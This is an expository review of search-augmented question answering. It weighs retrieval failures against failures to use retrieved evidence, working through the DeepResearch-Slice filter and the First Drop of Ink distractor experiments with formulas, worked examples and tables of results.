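# Retrieval recall versus evidence utilisation as the bottleneck in noisy search-augmented question answering

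## How search-augmented question answering works and where it can fail

In search-augmented question answering, a language model searches for information before it answers. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue a passage piece by piece. Without search, it answers from what it retained from training, which stops at a certain date and covers obscure subjects thinly, and its wrong answers are as fluent as its right ones. With a search engine, the system can first fetch relevant documents and then write its answer with their text available. Chatbots that cite web pages work this way, as do the "deep research" products that may run dozens of searches for a single request.

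A search-augmented system can fail because it never finds the document with the answer, or because it finds the document and still answers wrongly. The first failure calls for better search and the second for better reading of what was found, but someone who sees only the answer can't tell which one occurred.

### From question to answer

*A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the field developed. A classical search engine returns a ranked list of documents for a person to read. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds a language model that turns the documents into an answer, typically from a single query and a single batch of text. A search agent is a language model that issues its own queries over several steps, reads the results and decides when to answer.

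An invented question shows the difference. In what year did the lighthouse where the painter Marta Quill grew up switch to electric light? The answer is 1931, and establishing it takes two documents. A short biography places Quill's childhood at the Stennick Point lighthouse, and a history of that lighthouse gives the year of the conversion.

A one-shot system turns the question into a query, often by copying it unchanged. Its search component, the retriever, then scores the passages in the collection against that query. BM25, an old and still common scoring method, relies on word overlap. Newer "dense" retrievers use a neural network to turn queries and passages into lists of numbers and look for close matches, so "switch to electric light" can match "electrified" even though they share no words. The best few passages go into the context, which is all the text the model has when it answers.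 Researchers measure the context's length in tokens (word pieces). The model then acts as the reader, turning the supplied documents into an answer.

This will probably work poorly for the Quill question. The biography ranks high because it names the painter, while the lighthouse history ends up far down the list because it never mentions Quill.

An agent can search again after reading its first results. It can search for Quill's childhood home, learn the name Stennick Point, and then search for the lighthouse. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu and Zhu, 2026) tested six agents in a set-up where each search returned five results with snippets of at most 512 tokens each, and a separate "visit" action fetched a document's full text. Everything retrieved stayed in the context, which therefore grew with every step. Searching repeatedly can improve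 accuracy greatly. *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared a one-shot system with an agent, using the same BM25 retriever, on a version of *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), a benchmark of 830 hard questions over a fixed collection of about 100,000 web pages. The one-shot system answered 2.2% of the questions correctly and the agent 34.7%.

### A failure at every step

The system can fail before it searches. If the collection lacks the lighthouse history, no query will find it, and the system should decline to answer. *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System* (2024), which draws on case studies, lists this failure first and adds that the system may answer anyway when the collection contains related documents.

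A poor query can also cause the search to fail. An agent that focuses on the word "painter" may look for Quill's pictures of lighthouses and get only gallery pages. A sensible query can still fail if the history ranks fourteenth and the system passes along only five results. Even if the history is among those five, it may have a dull title and a snippet about roof repairs, so the agent opens a tourist page instead.

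Parts of a retrieved document can also be missing from the model's context. Systems truncate long pages, and some condense older results as the context fills up. If the year 1931 is in the fortieth paragraph and the system cuts the page after the thirtieth, the year won't reach the model even though the agent opened the right page.

Now suppose that both documents reach the context whole, along with a page about Stennick village, whose streets got electric lamps in 1912, and the model answers 1912. This is a clear failure of reading. A system can also fail at a later stage by producing no usable answer. One of Liu and Zhu's six agents, Tongyi DeepResearch, ended 38% of its attempts without an answer, nearly always because its context had overflowed. Graders also reject some answers that differ from the expected one only in formatting.

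The boundary between search failures and reading failures is partly a matter of definition. Wang and colleagues use three categories: a retrieval failure if no gold page surfaced, a selection failure if one surfaced but the agent never accessed its content, and a synthesis failure if the agent accessed it and still answered wrongly. Studies with only two categories differ on whether an unopened gold page counts as a search failure or a reading failure.

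### The terms the experiments use

Gold evidence is the passage or set of passages sufficient to answer the question. In the Marta Quill example, that means the biography and the lighthouse history together. The biography doesn't contain the answer, but it counts as gold because it supplies a link the answer needs. A distractor is a passage in the model's input that neither contains the answer nor supplies such a link. A random distractor is unrelated to the question, like a report on a chess tournament. A hard distractor is on the same subject and looks relevant, like the page on the village's street lamps.

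*The Powerless Noise* (2026), a reproduction of earlier experiments on two older models, Llama2 and MPT, compared hard distractors with random documents, always keeping the gold document in the input. Hard distractors consistently lowered accuracy. Random documents did no harm when the gold document was next to the question, but they did harm Llama2's accuracy when the gold document was further away.

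Retrieval recall measures how much of the gold evidence the search returns. Some studies report the share of evidence documents found, while others report the share of questions for which the search found at least one. An agent that finds only Quill's biography scores 0.5 on the first measure and 1 on the second, even though it still has no way to know the year.

In an oracle condition, experimenters give the reader model the gold evidence directly, so retrieval cannot fail. Closed-book accuracy measures how well the model answers from memory, with no documents. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) measured both in *Lost in the Middle*, using questions that people had typed into Google. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 56.1% closed-book and 88.3% when given only the passage containing the answer, so documents could add at most about 32 points for that model on those questions.

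### The accounting identity

Let R be the event that the search retrieved sufficient evidence. For any question R either happened or did not, so accuracy splits exactly:

P(correct) = P(R)·P(correct given R) + P(not R)·P(correct given not R)

Accuracy is r·u + (1 − r)·v, where r is P(R), u is the probability of a correct answer given R, and v is the probability of a correct answer without R. The quantity u is evidence utilisation, also written P(U given R).

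If r = 0.6, u = 0.9 and v = 0.1, then out of 100 questions the search finds sufficient evidence for 60, and the model gets 54 of those right. The search doesn't find sufficient evidence for the other 40, and the model gets 4 of those right. Overall accuracy is 0.54 + 0.04 = 0.58.

Those 4 come from memory and lucky guesses, which *DeepResearch-Slice* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) leaves out by writing accuracy as r·u alone. How much that omission matters depends on the questions. In Liu and Zhu's experiment, on the 366 questions where some agents had retrieved gold evidence and others had not, the agents without it were right only 2.2% of the time, against 73.8% for the agents with it. But *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that leading models of that year were right on 35–62% of questions where the documents didn't contain enough information to answer. Some of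 these were yes-or-no questions, which a random guess would get right half the time. For others, the documents held part of the chain of facts and the model filled in the rest from memory.

Whether improving search or reading helps more depends on v. In the worked example, raising r by 0.1 adds 0.1 × (u − v), or 0.08, while raising u by 0.1 adds 0.1 × r, or 0.06, so improving search helps slightly more. If v is 0.5 instead, as it might be on a benchmark full of well-known facts, the same improvement in search adds only 0.04, while the improvement in reading still adds 0.06. Improving reading now helps more, although neither the retriever nor the reader has changed.

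The identity holds for any system, but r, u and v are not independent. Retrieving fifty documents instead of five usually raises r, but it also fills the context with distractors, which may lower u. Liu and colleagues saw something similar when going from 20 retrieved documents to 50 improved GPT-3.5-Turbo by only about 1.5 points. Nor is u quite the same as oracle accuracy, because a real system retrieves evidence alongside other documents.

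The quantity v is also not quite the same as closed-book accuracy, because insufficient documents can supply a clue or lead a model to answer when it would otherwise have declined. Joren and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1% of questions with no documents and 52% with some.

The value of r also depends on what counts as successful retrieval (R). Joren and colleagues call a context sufficient if it supports some plausible answer, even an incorrect one, so a leaflet that misprints 1931 as 1921 would qualify. They applied this test with a language model, which agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 trial cases. Liu and Zhu use gold documents that human annotators marked in advance, and they count a wrong answer as a failure of use if the agent retrieved any one of them. In *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail*, Li and Zhao (2026) asked an agent to identify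 a particular scientific paper, and recorded separately whether the paper appeared in a result list and whether the agent tried to look inside it. With keyword search, the paper appeared for 476 of 540 questions and the agent tried to look inside it for 191, so r for the same run is 0.88 or 0.35, depending on the definition.

### How the question arose

Early work gave good reason to focus on the retriever. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez et al., 2020), which gave RAG its name, paired a text generator with a search over 21 million Wikipedia passages. Replacing BM25 with a retriever trained for the task raised exact-match accuracy on one standard question set from 31.8% to 44.0%.

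*Lost in the Middle* shifted attention to the reader, the model that answers from the retrieved passages. Liu and colleagues put one answering passage among 9, 19 or 29 hard distractors and varied only its position. Models did best when the passage came first or last. With the passage in the middle, GPT-3.5-Turbo's score dropped by more than 20 points, and in the worst cases it scored lower than it did with no documents.

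Both results come from models that are now long out of date. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the position test with 20 documents. In English, scores at the best and worst positions differed by 2.1 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and by 6.8 for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model. However, their distractors were random, whereas the 2023 distractors were hard, so the comparison favours the newer models by an unknown amount.

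### The dispute

Researchers disagree about whether retrieval or utilisation limits these systems more. Lu and colleagues argue that it is utilisation, and that the field has put nearly all its effort into search. In *UTILMEM* (2026), a test of systems that look up past conversations, answers improved with recall but still fell short of the oracle level when recall was high. By contrast, Liu and Zhu found that for five of their six agents, most errors occurred when the agent never retrieved a gold document. Retrieval failure was also the most common error in *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (2026), at 11–46% of all questions depending on the configuration. In other studies, the balance of failures varied with the model or the questions. Among 3,273 agent errors in *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026), 35.7% came from the wrong document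 and 28.8% from a wrong answer drawn from the right page, with stronger models leaning towards the second kind. Wang and colleagues, using one agent throughout, found that retrieval failures made up 42.7–46.5% of all outcomes on the hard web questions, while synthesis failures dominated on two sets of Wikipedia questions, at 48.2–60.1%.

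## The claim that utilisation is the bottleneck: DeepResearch-Slice

Lu and colleagues, at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the delivery company Meituan, make the most direct case that reading limits these systems more than searching does. They argue that the field wrongly assumes a language model will answer correctly once the system has retrieved the document with the answer. In their account, the model can still miss the answer in the middle of a long context, follow a distractor, or rely on its memory instead of the text. They call this loss the retrieval–utilisation gap and propose a filter, DeepResearch-Slice, to close it.

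### The formula and what it leaves out

Lu and colleagues define R as the event that the search has fetched at least one passage with sufficient evidence to answer the question. U is the event that the model successfully uses that evidence in its answer. Their formula is:

P(correct) = P(R and U) = P(R)·P(U given R)

The second equality holds by the definition of conditional probability. The first is an assumption that the system retrieved and used evidence for every correct answer. In the notation of the accounting identity, this sets v, the chance of being right without the evidence, to zero.

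For some tasks that is exactly right. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026) applies the same formula to a system that picks one software tool from a large catalogue to carry out a user's request. A retriever shortlists tools and a language model chooses from the shortlist, so the model can't choose a tool that the retriever missed. With five tools on the shortlist, the retriever included the right one for 86.4% of requests, and the model chose correctly for 87.6% of those. The product, 75.7%, is the accuracy of the whole system.

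Question answering is different because the model can answer some questions from memory. On the hard web questions that Liu and Zhu studied, v was close to zero, but it is much larger on easier material. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) mainly trains a search agent by rewarding correct answers, but it also tests Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, with no documents. The model got 40.8% of TriviaQA's quiz questions right, and 3.1% of those in MuSiQue, which require combining several facts.

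Under the one-term formula, u is overall accuracy divided by r. In the earlier worked example (r = 0.6, u = 0.9, v = 0.1), accuracy is 0.58, so this gives 0.97 instead of 0.9. If v is 0.5, accuracy is 0.74 and the result is 1.23, which is impossible for a probability. Leaving out v therefore makes reading look better than it is. It also overstates the gain from better search, which is u − v for each extra question with evidence, not u. Both errors work against Lu and colleagues' conclusion, so the omission can't have led them to it.

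Their definition of R causes more trouble. It requires one passage that suffices by itself, but the question about Marta Quill's lighthouse takes two documents to answer. Under a literal reading, R fails for that question even when both documents have been retrieved. If any useful passage counts, R holds when only the biography has been retrieved, and the wrong answer that follows is counted as the reader's failure. Three of the six datasets in the paper consist of questions that need several facts, and Lu and colleagues don't explain how they apply R to them.

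### The pilot study

To support the claim, Lu and colleagues ran a pilot study in which they placed the gold evidence in the context and surrounded it with varying amounts of distractor text. This oracle condition with added noise is a sound design. Because the evidence is always in the context, P(R) is 1, the term for answers without evidence disappears from the full identity, and accuracy equals u. Any fall in accuracy as the noise grows is therefore a fall in u. They report that accuracy dropped significantly as the share of noise rose.

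DeepResearch-Slice reports little about its pilot. The introduction says that leading models, including GPT-5 and strong open ones, often failed even with the answer in their context. GPT-5 is the only model named, and the paper doesn't give the dataset, the kind of distractor, the noise levels or any scores. It also includes a chart in which the gap between successful retrieval and correct answers widens as tasks get harder, but it never gives the explanation of the difficulty setting that a footnote promises. In one worked example, GPT-5 retrieves the right document and answers wrongly, which shows that the failure happens but not how often.

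The paper's submission history lists only one version, which Lu and colleagues submitted on 16 December 2025 with the comment "Ongoing work", so no later version supplies the pilot's missing figures. A follow-up from the same group, *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), doesn't give them either. It does make the related observation that the *Search-R1* agent was less accurate on attempts where it had retrieved more text, for both simple and multi-step questions.

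That pattern is weak evidence of distraction, as Xu and colleagues partly concede when they mention confounding factors. A hard question makes an agent search longer and also makes it more likely to fail. Liu and Zhu controlled for difficulty by comparing different agents on the same question. Where agents disagreed, the ones that answered correctly had made 14 fewer searches on average, but their recall of the gold evidence was also 54 percentage points higher. Liu and Zhu interpret this as a sign that failing causes long searches at least as much as long searches cause failure.

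The pilot suggests that, in at least one set-up with at least one model, adding distractors made a reader worse at using evidence it had. The size of the effect is unknown, as is whether it would appear in the strongest current models.

Even with full numbers, a test that fixes P(R) at 1 couldn't establish that utilisation is *the* bottleneck, because it excludes retrieval failures. If noise lowers u from 0.9 to 0.7, a system whose search finds the evidence for 90 questions in 100 loses 10 questions to search and 27 to reading. A system that finds the evidence for only 50 loses 50 to search and 15 to reading. The same pilot result fits both cases, and telling them apart requires a measurement of r in the working system, which Lu and colleagues don't give.

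### How the filter works

As a remedy, Lu and colleagues propose showing the reader less text by adding a step between the search and the answer that cuts the retrieved documents down to a few short extracts.

The step treats each document as a numbered sequence of tokens. For each useful stretch of text, a small prediction component called the slice head outputs three numbers giving the document, the start and the end. The output (2, 1840, 1862) means tokens 1,840 to 1,862 of the second document. Lu and colleagues trained the slice head on examples with the correct stretches labelled, aiming for the selection that covers the gold evidence in the fewest tokens.

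Ordinary program code then looks up the positions, copies the words between them exactly, joins the pieces, and can tag each piece with its source document. The reader gets only the question, any reasoning so far and the extracts, and writes an answer.

The slice head outputs only positions, so it can't make up text the way a summarising model can. Anyone checking the answer can also trace each extract to its source. Lu and colleagues call this "zero-hallucination grounding", but the guarantee covers only the extracts. The slice head can still select the wrong sentence, and the reader model still writes the answer in its own words.

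The Quill question shows what a cut can lose. An ideal selection would keep the biography's sentence about her childhood at Stennick Point and the lighthouse history's sentence about the 1931 conversion. If the slice head skips the biography because it mentions no electric light, the reader has the date but nothing to connect it with Quill. If it also keeps "electric lamps arrived in 1912" from the page about the village, it cuts the surrounding paragraph about street lighting, which would have shown that the sentence was irrelevant.

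There is some evidence that this loss matters. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Evidence Highlighting for Frozen LLMs*, trained a small model to mark the important parts of a text, then compared deleting everything else with keeping the full text and adding the marks. Deletion helped on a product-recommendation task where a few clues lie in a long purchase history, but hurt on HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions combine facts from two Wikipedia articles. Marking without deleting helped on both. Their explanation is that the text between the clues connects them.

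### The argument from limited attention

Lu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect the filter to win. Take a context of N segments, one of them gold and the rest noise, and suppose the model can effectively attend to only T of them. When N is much larger than T, they treat attention as a random draw, so the chance that the model attends to the gold segment is T/N. Write c for P(correct given gold segment), the chance of answering correctly once the model has it. Then accuracy without a filter is about:

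(T/N)·c

Now let q be the filter's selection recall, the chance that it keeps the gold segment. Accuracy with the filter is at least:

q·c

The second expression doesn't contain N, so the filter should do better whenever q is greater than T/N, and its advantage should increase as the context grows.

With T = 10, q = 0.7 and c = 0.9, the predictions are:

| Segments in context (N) | Chance of attending to gold (T/N) | Accuracy without filter | Accuracy with filter, at least |
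|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 90% | 63% |
| 20 | 0.5 | 45% | 63% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 9% | 63% |

The two approaches perform equally well at T/q, here about 14 segments. In shorter contexts filtering hurts, because it discards the gold segment 30% of the time when the model would have coped with the unfiltered context. The argument for filtering therefore depends on N being large compared with T, and on two assumptions that other experiments call into question.

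A language model doesn't pick segments at random. It weights each token by how well it matches the attention query. *The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) uses the softmax formula behind those weights to explain why misleading passages hurt more than unrelated ones. If the question is about a lighthouse, a passage about it should stand out from reports of chess tournaments, however many reports there are.

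Their measurements agree. They always included the gold passage and tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model that Lu and colleagues use, on Natural Questions (NQ), a set of questions people typed into Google. When they padded the context with unrelated Wikipedia passages, accuracy fell from 88.5% at 4,000 tokens to 82.5% at 128,000. When they padded it with a repeated filler sentence, accuracy fell from 89.0% to 87.0%, which could be chance with 200 questions per score. If the model had already been past its capacity at 4,000 tokens, the T/N rule would predict accuracy under 3% at 128,000. The rule can fit the results for unrelated passages only if T is about 119,000 tokens, and with a capacity that large it would not apply to a context of a few passages.

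Similar-looking alternatives don't produce a T/N collapse either. In *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud*, the model's accuracy in choosing a tool fell from 82.9% to 81.0% when the shortlist grew from 15 tools to 50. If the model could consider only a fixed number of tools, drawn at random, its accuracy would have fallen to about 25%.

Accuracy also should not fall to zero as N grows, although the formula predicts that it will. A model that ignored every document would still answer 40.8% of the TriviaQA questions correctly, as the *Search-R1* test without documents showed. Documents can push accuracy below this closed-book level by misleading the model, but that is a different mechanism from running out of attention.

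The other assumption is that q stays constant as N grows. The slice head also has to read the retrieved text, so long inputs could impair it as they do the reader. When the input to the highlighting model of Li, Shi and colleagues grew from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, the share of the evidence it marked fell from 0.755 to 0.689. *Training Documents Reranker with Search Rubrics for Deep Research Agent* (2026) reports a comparable limit for a model that reorders search results by relevance. Giving it more documents to sort improved the final answers at first, but the gains levelled off and could reverse beyond 30 documents on one dataset and 40 on another. The suggested cause is the length of the reranker's input.

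A slice head that looked at one document at a time would avoid this, but its errors would accumulate. If it wrongly kept a passage from 5% of the distractors, the reader would receive about five bad extracts from a context of 100 segments and about fifty from one of 1,000. The formula's value of c would then no longer apply, because it measures accuracy when the reader has the gold segment and no distracting text.

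A fall from 0.755 to 0.689 is still mild compared with the T/N rule, under which the same growth in length would have reduced the figure to 0.19. But ordinary reading also declines gently, at least among unrelated passages, so the large advantage in the bottom row of the table has little support. Knowing the slice head's actual q would help settle this. Lu and colleagues write that its recall correlates strongly with final accuracy, but they report neither the recall nor the correlation.

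### The results and their baseline

Lu and colleagues tested the filter with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the reader, training the slice head but keeping the reader's weights frozen. Average accuracy over six datasets rose from 19.1% to 33.0%, a relative improvement of 73%. The first two columns of figures below are theirs. The last two come from Jin and colleagues, who tested the 7B Qwen2.5 model on the same datasets, once with no documents and once with three retrieved passages supplied whole.

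| Dataset | Baseline | With filter | No documents | Three whole passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 13.4% | 32.8% | 13.4% | 34.9% |
| TriviaQA | 40.8% | 57.5% | 40.8% | 58.5% |
| PopQA | 14.0% | 36.8% | 14.0% | 39.2% |
| HotpotQA | 18.3% | 30.6% | 18.3% | 29.9% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 25.0% | 28.2% | 25.0% | 23.5% |
| MuSiQue | 3.1% | 12.0% | 3.1% | 5.8% |
| Average | 19.1% | 33.0% | 19.1% | 32.0% |

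NQ and HotpotQA also supplied training data, which could have inflated the filter's results on them. This seems to have made little difference, since the average gain is 15.9 points on those two datasets and 12.9 on the other four.

The baseline is a much bigger problem. Lu and colleagues describe it as "search-then-read", with the full retrieved documents placed in the context, but its scores on all six datasets are identical to those Jin and colleagues report for the model with no documents. A run that read retrieved documents would be very unlikely to match all six by chance, so the baseline very probably answered from memory. If so, the 73% is the combined benefit of searching and filtering over not searching at all, and the filter accounts for an unknown part of it.

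Against three whole passages, a fairer comparison, the filter's lead shrinks to one percentage point, 33.0% to 32.0%. The filter trails on the three single-fact datasets (NQ, TriviaQA and PopQA) and leads on the three whose questions need several facts, most clearly on MuSiQue.

This comparison spans two papers, and Lu and colleagues don't state which retriever they used or how many passages it returned. They may have used the *Search-R1* set-up, a dense retriever returning three passages per search, since the group's follow-up copies it. If so, the contexts were short, and by the T/N argument the filter has no advantage in short contexts. The lead on multi-fact questions could come from cleaner evidence or from extra searches. The reader in DeepResearch-Slice receives intermediate reasoning, which suggests more than one round of search, while Jin and colleagues' system with three whole passages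 searched once.

These results all use the retrieval setting that Lu and colleagues call "Clean", a term they don't define. They list robustness "across noise levels and search settings" among their contributions but report no scores for a noisy setting, so the prediction that the filter's advantage grows with noise is untested.

One result in the table does fit their worry about reading. On 2WikiMultiHopQA the model scored 25.0% from memory and 23.5% with three retrieved passages, so the passages didn't help and may have hurt. But they may have lacked the evidence, in which case the problem was the search. To tell which, we would need a separate score for the questions whose evidence was retrieved, with and without the filter, on the same passages.

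## Misleading passages in long contexts: the First Drop of Ink experiments

In the pilot behind DeepResearch-Slice, Lu and colleagues kept the gold evidence in the context and added noise around it, but they published no scores. Gao and colleagues, at Texas A&M University and Nvidia, ran the same kind of test at full scale and presented it at ICML 2026. They always included the gold passage and kept the context length constant while swapping harmless passages for misleading ones. Accuracy usually fell steeply as the first few per cent of misleading passages went in, then levelled off. They named the paper after the way a drop of ink clouds a glass of water.

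### What went into the context

Gao and colleagues took questions from NQ, TriviaQA, PopQA and HotpotQA, with 200 questions for every setting. They tested six context lengths, from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, and twelve proportions of hard distractors, from 0 to 100%. Each passage had 100–150 tokens, so the shortest contexts held about thirty passages and the longest about a thousand. The passages were in random order.

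First Drop of Ink took its hard distractors from Wikipedia, using BM25 to search for passages on the question's subject. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then read the results, and any passage that contained the answer was discarded because it would have been extra evidence. The rest of the context was either random distractors, meaning arbitrary Wikipedia passages, or filler, meaning a few words about green grass and blue sky, repeated.

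GPT-4o-mini also graded the answers. A manual check of 400 grades found 17 right answers marked wrong. But each score is based on only 200 questions, so chance alone can move it by four to seven points in either direction. The overall pattern is therefore better evidence than any single comparison.

The First Drop of Ink experiments tested four open models: Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.1-8B, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-Next-80B. The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters.

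### How accuracy fell

These are the accuracies on NQ with 128,000 tokens of context, where filler takes up whatever space the hard distractors don't.

| Share of hard distractors | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55.5% | 87.0% | 68.0% | 91.5% |
| 1% | 35.0% | 85.5% | 69.0% | 88.0% |
| 5% | 30.0% | 76.0% | 42.5% | 87.0% |
| 10% | 29.0% | 72.5% | 45.5% | 84.5% |
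| 40% | 29.5% | 66.0% | 41.0% | 82.0% |
| 100% | 23.0% | 62.0% | 32.5% | 77.5% |

To measure how early the loss comes, Gao and colleagues define a drop ratio:

Drop ratio = (accuracy at 0% hard − accuracy at 10% hard) / (accuracy at 0% hard − accuracy at 100% hard)

If every hard distractor did the same harm, the first tenth of them would cause a tenth of the loss, a ratio of 0.1. The paper's example is a ratio of 0.58 for Qwen2.5-7B in the setting above, but the accuracies in its appendix give (68.0 − 45.5) / (68.0 − 32.5) = 0.63 for that model. The figure of 0.58 fits Llama-3.1-8B, so this looks like a slip. It doesn't affect the argument, since both ratios are about six times 0.1. The ratio for Qwen3-Next-80B is 0.50.

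The other datasets show the same pattern, though less consistently. Each cell below gives accuracy with 0%, 10% and 100% hard distractors, again at 128,000 tokens with filler.

| Dataset | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 96.0 → 83.5 → 77.5 | 81.0 → 41.0 → 32.0 | 99.5 → 95.5 → 87.0 |
| PopQA | 92.0 → 78.5 → 75.0 | 86.0 → 47.0 → 28.0 | 98.0 → 94.0 → 80.0 |
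| HotpotQA | 70.0 → 47.5 → 48.0 | 68.5 → 35.0 → 18.5 | 90.0 → 76.0 → 69.0 |

The strongest model shows a much weaker early drop on easy questions. Its ratio on PopQA is 0.22, only about twice the linear value, and most of its loss there came after the first tenth.

The ratio also becomes meaningless when the total loss is small. On HotpotQA with random distractors instead of filler, Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.0%, 43.5% and 48.0%, so the ratio is 5.5. Hard distractors did little there because the random passages had already lowered accuracy. With no hard distractors, the same model scored 80.0% at 4,000 tokens.

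How much random passages hurt depends heavily on the model. On NQ, as random passages filled the context from 4,000 tokens to 128,000, Llama-3.1-8B fell only from 88.5% to 82.5%, while Qwen2.5-7B, the reader in DeepResearch-Slice, fell from 78.5% to 44.5%. Qwen2.5-7B's loss is severe, but far smaller than Lu and colleagues' T/N model predicts.

### Why the curve is steep at the start

Gao and colleagues explain the shape through attention, the calculation by which a language model decides how much each earlier token should influence the next one. For the last position in the input, where the answer begins, the model gives every earlier token j a score z_j, known as a logit. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

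weight of token j = e^(z_j) / (sum of e^z over all tokens)

Because the scores are exponents, a small difference in score makes a large difference in weight.

Now suppose that all tokens of one kind have the same score: z_g for the gold passage, z_h for hard distractors, z_e for the weaker distractors (filler or random) and z_o for the question and instructions. Let the gold passage have T_g tokens, the distractors T_d in total and the question and instructions T_o. If a share p of the distractor tokens is hard, the gold passage's total weight is:

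A(p) = T_g·e^(z_g) / [T_g·e^(z_g) + p·T_d·e^(z_h) + (1 − p)·T_d·e^(z_e) + T_o·e^(z_o)]

Dividing the top and the bottom by T_g·e^(z_g) leaves only differences between scores. Write Δh for z_g − z_h, the margin by which gold tokens outscore hard ones, and define Δe and Δo in the same way. Then:

A(p) = 1 / [1 + (1 − p)·a + p·b + c]

where a = (T_d/T_g)·e^(−Δe), b = (T_d/T_g)·e^(−Δh) and c = (T_o/T_g)·e^(−Δo).

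Gao and colleagues omit T_g, the length of the gold passage, from these three definitions, which makes a, b and c too large by a factor of 100–150. The ratio b/a is unaffected, so their conclusion about the shape still holds. But T_g matters for the size of the effect, as the figures below show.

Hard distractors resemble the answer more than weak ones do, so Δh is smaller than Δe and b is larger than a. With D as the denominator, the slope of the curve is −(b − a)/D², which is negative, so the gold passage always loses weight as p rises. The second derivative is 2(b − a)²/D³, which is positive, so the curve is convex. It falls fastest at the start and then flattens because each extra hard passage adds the same amount to the denominator, and that amount matters less once the denominator is large.

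The paper's illustration has one gold passage and 100 distractors, all equally long. The gold passage has a score of 9, each hard distractor 8 and each easy distractor 1. If all the distractors are easy, the gold passage's weight is e⁹ / (e⁹ + 100·e¹), or 8,103 / 8,375, which is 0.97. If ten are hard, its weight falls to 8,103 / (8,103 + 10 × 2,981 + 90 × 2.7), which is 0.21.

| Hard distractors among the 100 | Gold passage's share of attention |
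|---|---|
| 0 | 97% |
| 1 | 71% |
| 10 | 21% |
| 50 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |

With ten hard distractors, the gold passage still has more weight than any other single passage (21% against about 8% each), but less than the others combined.

Accuracy doesn't follow attention this closely. Llama-3.1-8B answered 62% of the NQ questions with a thousand hard distractors around the gold passage, even though a calculation like this would give that passage a few per cent of the attention at most. The formula accounts for the direction and general shape of the accuracy curve, but it can't predict scores.

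### Share of the context, or number of passages?

The paper doesn't draw out one consequence of the formula. The term p·b equals (p·T_d/T_g)·e^(−Δh), where p·T_d is the number of hard tokens. Once hard distractors dominate the denominator, their number is what counts, and their share of the context shouldn't matter much.

The appendix has the numbers to check this. Hard distractors take up about 12,800 tokens, or roughly a hundred passages, when they make up 80% of a 16,000-token context, 40% of 32,000, 20% of 64,000 or 10% of 128,000. The rest of the context is filler. This table gives the points lost on NQ compared with a context of the same length and no hard distractors.

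| Context length | Hard share | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 80% | −12.0 | −7.0 |
| 32,000 | 40% | −13.0 | −8.5 |
| 64,000 | 20% | −11.0 | −6.5 |
| 128,000 | 10% | −14.5 | −7.0 |

The loss hardly changes as the share varies eightfold. The same holds for Qwen3-Next-80B on the other three datasets, within about five points. Results for Qwen2.5-7B are more erratic, with losses between 13.5 and 22.5 points on NQ.

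"The first 10%" is a somewhat misleading description because the number of passages it covers depends on context length. At 128,000 tokens it means about a hundred misleading passages, which is more than many search systems show a model. At 4,000 tokens it means about three, which had no measurable effect on Llama-3.1-8B's score on NQ (89.0% without them, 89.5% with them). The model scored 82.5% when all of the roughly thirty distractors at that length were misleading. The image of a single drop of ink overstates the effect in short contexts. It fits weak readers in long contexts better, since about ten misleading passages in 128,000 tokens lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on TriviaQA from 81.0% to 63.0%.

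### The measured margins and the temperature test

The explanation requires models to score hard distractors much closer to the gold passage than they score filler. Gao and colleagues measured this in Llama-3.1-8B. A model computes attention in many parallel units called heads, and only 1–2% of them are responsible for most of the retrieval of relevant text. The researchers used 50 questions to identify those heads and the other 150 to measure the score margins.

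Gold tokens scored about 7–10 higher than filler tokens but only 2–3 higher than hard distractors. These margins differed by 5.83 on average, so a hard token gets about 340 (e^5.83) times as much attention as a filler token. When a tenth of the distractors are hard, they get 97% of the attention that goes to distractors. The average difference was even larger in Llama-3.2-1B, at 6.52.

Once the formula includes the gold passage's length, these margins also account for the difference between short and long contexts. If Δh is 2.5 and passages have 125 tokens, b is about 2.5 in a 4,000-token context and about 84 in a 128,000-token one. Making a tenth of the distractors hard then reduces the attention on the gold passage by about a fifth in the short context and about nine-tenths in the long one.

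This analysis has two weak points. The factor of 340 compares hard distractors with a repeated filler sentence, which no search engine would return, and ordinary unrelated passages probably compete more strongly than the filler does. The margins are also averages over a passage's tokens, whereas softmax exponentiates each token's score separately, so a passage with a few strongly matching words gets more weight than its average score suggests.

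Gao and colleagues lowered the temperature, τ, of the attention softmax to 0.9 in Llama-3.1-8B, and accuracy on NQ got worse at every share of hard distractors. Softmax divides every score by τ before taking the exponential, so a value below 1 widens the gaps between scores. This should sharpen attention in favour of the highest-scoring tokens, which is an obvious remedy if attention is spread too thinly. (This is not the temperature setting that controls how varied a chatbot's answers are.)

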